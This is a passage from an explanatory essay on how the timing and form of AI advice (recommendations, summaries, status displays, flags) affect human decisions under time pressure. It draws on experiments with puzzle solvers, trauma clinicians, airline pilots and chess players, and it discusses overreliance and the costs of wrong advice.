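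People who saw the AI's advice before answering followed wrong or second-best recommendations 59% of the time with timers and 41% without. Those who answered first followed them 44% of the time with timers and 36% without. With timers, people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle and those who answered first took 55, but their scores (0.74 and 0.76) did not differ significantly. Without timers, the order made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or overreliance.

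Advice also seems to have reduced how much people's scores fell when they hurried. The average score of people without AI was 0.66 without timers and 0.51 with them, whereas the scores of people with advice fell by only about 0.03. But unaided people's scores didn't fall in the first experiment, so this benefit is less certain than the gain in speed. With timers, advice first again gave the most points per minute, at 1.08, compared with 0.83 for advice after and 0.70 for no AI.

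### What points per minute hides

The points-per-minute measure treats a wrong prescription only as a missed point. Someone who accepted every recommendation after five seconds would earn 8.4 points per minute, more than seven times the best result in the table. But they would also give two in ten aliens a wrong medicine and another two a second-best one.

The ranking can change if errors do harm. In the first experiment, people under time pressure who saw the advice first gained 1.11 points per minute and missed 0.43. Those who saw it afterwards gained 0.80 and missed 0.27. If a missed point does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a gained point does good, the slower order is better. This assumes that an alien left untreated for lack of time comes to no harm, which would be unrealistic for patients in a crowded emergency department.

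A trauma doctor with a single patient would spend 17 more seconds with the slower order to raise the chance of a right decision by perhaps three percentage points, if that difference is real. The wait would be worthwhile only if a wrong decision did as much harm as a delay of more than nine minutes. Failing to give blood to a child who is bleeding heavily could easily do that much harm, but giving blood unnecessarily might not.

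The extra time may also be shorter in practice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that once people had answered a question alone, they spent only about four seconds on their second decision, and about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. When advice comes after a first answer, most of the extra time is then spent on that first answer, which a trauma doctor often forms anyway while listening to the ambulance crew.

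The best order may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups based on how often they followed wrong or second-best advice. On hard timed puzzles, the group that followed such advice more often scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came afterwards. The other group scored about the same either way and was faster when the advice came first.

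A system could perhaps learn which order suits each user, since people's overreliance in the first half of a session predicted their overreliance in the second half. Personality questionnaires predicted it much less well. But the comparison was exploratory, and people who followed bad advice less often would be expected to score higher. A hospital would also need many decisions from each doctor to learn the pattern, and a doctor may make only a few a month.

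### Trauma doctors and late recommendations

The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues tested recommendations on people trained to make such decisions. Its 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care physicians, and other clinicians from six US health systems. Each went through 12 cases based on real children and decided, among other things, whether the child needed blood and whether the child needed brain surgery.

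The researchers chose cases that were borderline for one of the two treatments. Each clinician had no AI for three cases, a summary for three, and a summary plus recommendations for six. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician could receive were wrong. The researchers excluded one clinician who had technical trouble, leaving 816 decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
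|---|---|---|
| Summary and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means that the odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI. Clinicians without AI were right about 56% of the time, and that ratio would raise this to 70%. The raw gain was smaller, roughly nine percentage points, because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as specialty and whether the decision was borderline.

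Only the first comparison, between the summary with a recommendation and no AI, was significant. People didn't do significantly better with the summary alone than with no AI, but that doesn't show that the recommendation made the difference, because the direct test of adding one, in the last row, is inconclusive. Nobody saw a recommendation without a summary, so the experiment also can't show how people would have done with only the words "Give blood now".

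How clinicians used the recommendations gives more reason for doubt. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, they answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. In another 66, they had already chosen the wrong answer when the recommendation appeared, and they switched to the right one only 15 times.

Clinicians resisted wrong recommendations just as firmly. On 31 occasions, they had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they abandoned it only twice. Anchoring on their own answers would produce both results, but clinicians who knew the system made mistakes also had good reason to be cautious.

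The fifteen corrections are less than 4% of the 408 decisions in that condition, so they can't account for the whole gain. Part of the gain appeared before clinicians saw a recommendation. Answers they settled on while listening to the case were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% with the summary alone, even though the screens showed the same kind of information until then. Some of this gap arises because the 64% figure leaves out mistakes that clinicians later corrected. The rest could be chance, or clinicians may have taken more care because they expected to check their answers against a recommendation.

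The displays didn't measurably slow anyone down. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found even a wrong recommendation useful "because it forces me to stop and think," while a surgical trainee worried about being afraid to go against a recommendation. Several participants worried about the legal consequences of overruling the system.

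They worried less about the summary, which one called "pretty objective". But a summary can also influence a doctor's decision by emphasizing the wrong finding or leaving out one that nobody has collected yet, and its influence is less obvious than a recommendation's.

### Pilots with the wrong advice

Wrong advice did far more harm in an experiment with airline pilots. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail, and a pilot needs to know which, because wing stalls and tail stalls require nearly opposite recovery actions. But pilots can't see the tail from the cockpit. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93% said they relied mainly on looking for ice.

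Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared a summary with a recommendation. The summary was a status display showing where the ice was, and the recommendation was a command display showing the pilot how to respond. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, nine with the status display, nine with the command display and nine with neither. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had it on the tail and four had none. The information was right 70% of the time.

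Pilots with either display did better than those without one when the display was right, and worse when it was wrong. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39% of cases, more than with no aid at all. If *r* is how often the aid is right, it reduces stalls only if

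18*r* + 89 × (1 − *r*) < 30,

which means it has to be right more than about 83% of the time. The exact threshold isn't reliable with so few pilots, but the calculation shows why being right most of the time may not be good enough. The loss from a wrong display was about five times the gain from a right one.

Wrong information did more harm with the command display, which told pilots what to do, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to choose an action, a step that a pilot given only the action can skip, and choosing may leave a moment to notice that the controls don't feel right. The simulator reproduced the shaking that real ice causes, so pilots could check the display against what they felt.

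Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be better than commands in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, in a paper that Sarter co-wrote, suggest that a command may be preferable when a pilot has to respond immediately to something like a stall, even at the risk of a wrong action in some cases. They favor the status display if a wrong action would be very harmful or the pilot has more time.

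Bragg and colleagues' exception only partly covers the trauma doctor. A child who is bleeding to death needs an immediate response, which favors a recommendation, but a wrong response could also be very harmful, which favors a summary. Their two criteria don't determine which consideration should take priority when both apply.

### Pointing to the problem without solving it

An aid can also tell people that a decision is critical without telling them what to choose. In a chess experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, about 300 players from 55 countries played full games with an AI aid. At critical moments, the AI either revealed the best move, only flagged that the moment was critical, or gave no help.

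Players who saw the best move did better on that move than those who saw only the flag, and both groups did better than players without help. But after the AI gave players a move, they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The flag made players slow down and think, and they also played better afterwards.

The aftereffect of following a recommendation matters in a trauma bay, where giving blood is one decision in a series. A doctor who follows a recommendation without working out why the child is bleeding may be less prepared to decide whether the child needs surgery. However, continuing a familiar treatment protocol could be easier than continuing a chess game from a position that someone else's idea created.

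The flag alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, but it gave weaker players less. An experienced trauma doctor might therefore need only "Check for bleeding", while a new one might need "Give blood now". But a flag takes time to act on, and Poulidis and colleagues favor a specific recommendation when speed is critical and the system is reliable.

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest another way an aid could help without choosing the treatment. It could tell the doctor whether more information is worth waiting for, for example by showing that a scan would take ten minutes and be unlikely to change the recommendation. A plain recommendation doesn't help the doctor decide whether to act now or learn more. The researchers haven't tested the idea, and the aid would have to estimate how the child's condition might change during the wait.

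### Why the results differ

AIs with similar accuracy had quite different effects in these experiments. The recommendations for trauma doctors were right 75% of the time, the alien advice scored 0.70 and the icing display was right 70% of the time, yet only the icing display looks likely to have done more harm than good. The effect depends on how the AI compares with a person working alone and on how much damage its errors do. Hurried people solving the alien puzzles alone scored 0.51 to 0.59, so advice that scored 0.70 could help them a lot. Pilots without an aid already avoided a stall 70% of the time.

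By the same reasoning, the trauma doctors could have gained more from the recommendations. A doctor who waited for every recommendation and followed it would have been right 75% of the time, compared with roughly 65% for clinicians with recommendations. This doesn't show that real doctors should defer to such a system, because the researchers set its accuracy themselves and chose cases that were hard for people. For decisions about brain surgery, they also counted whatever the child's doctors had done as the right answer.

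*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a model of what influences people's dependence on an aid: the aid's reliability and transparency, the difficulty of the problem, and whether the aid only diagnoses or also advises an action. These distinctions are useful, but the list leaves out the person's expertise and the timing of the advice.

Expertise seems to make people rely less on AI, as it did with the pathologists. This helps protect them from wrong advice, but it can also keep them from benefiting from right advice, as the trauma doctors' 51 uncorrected mistakes suggest. The protection is also unreliable, since wrong information still led the professional pilots to stall in most cases, perhaps because few had much experience of ice on the tail.

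The timing of a recommendation determines whether people anchor on the AI's answer or their own. The pilots got their information as the emergency began, while most of the trauma doctors had already answered when the recommendation appeared. An earlier recommendation might have corrected more of the doctors' mistakes, but it would probably also have led them away from more right answers. People who rely on a single cue when hurried may use an early recommendation as that cue.

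People also need to be able to spot an error in the time they have. In the alien puzzles, the screen showed everything people needed to check the advice, and the explanation pointed to the relevant rule. Pilots, however, couldn't see the ice and had to judge it from the feel of the aircraft. The FDA assumes that clinicians making urgent decisions won't have time to review the basis of the advice, but some errors take longer to spot than others. A doctor may be able to spot a slipped cuff by feeling the child's pulse. But if the recommendation rests on a risk score that weights a dozen findings wrongly, even an experienced doctor is unlikely to find the error in a minute.
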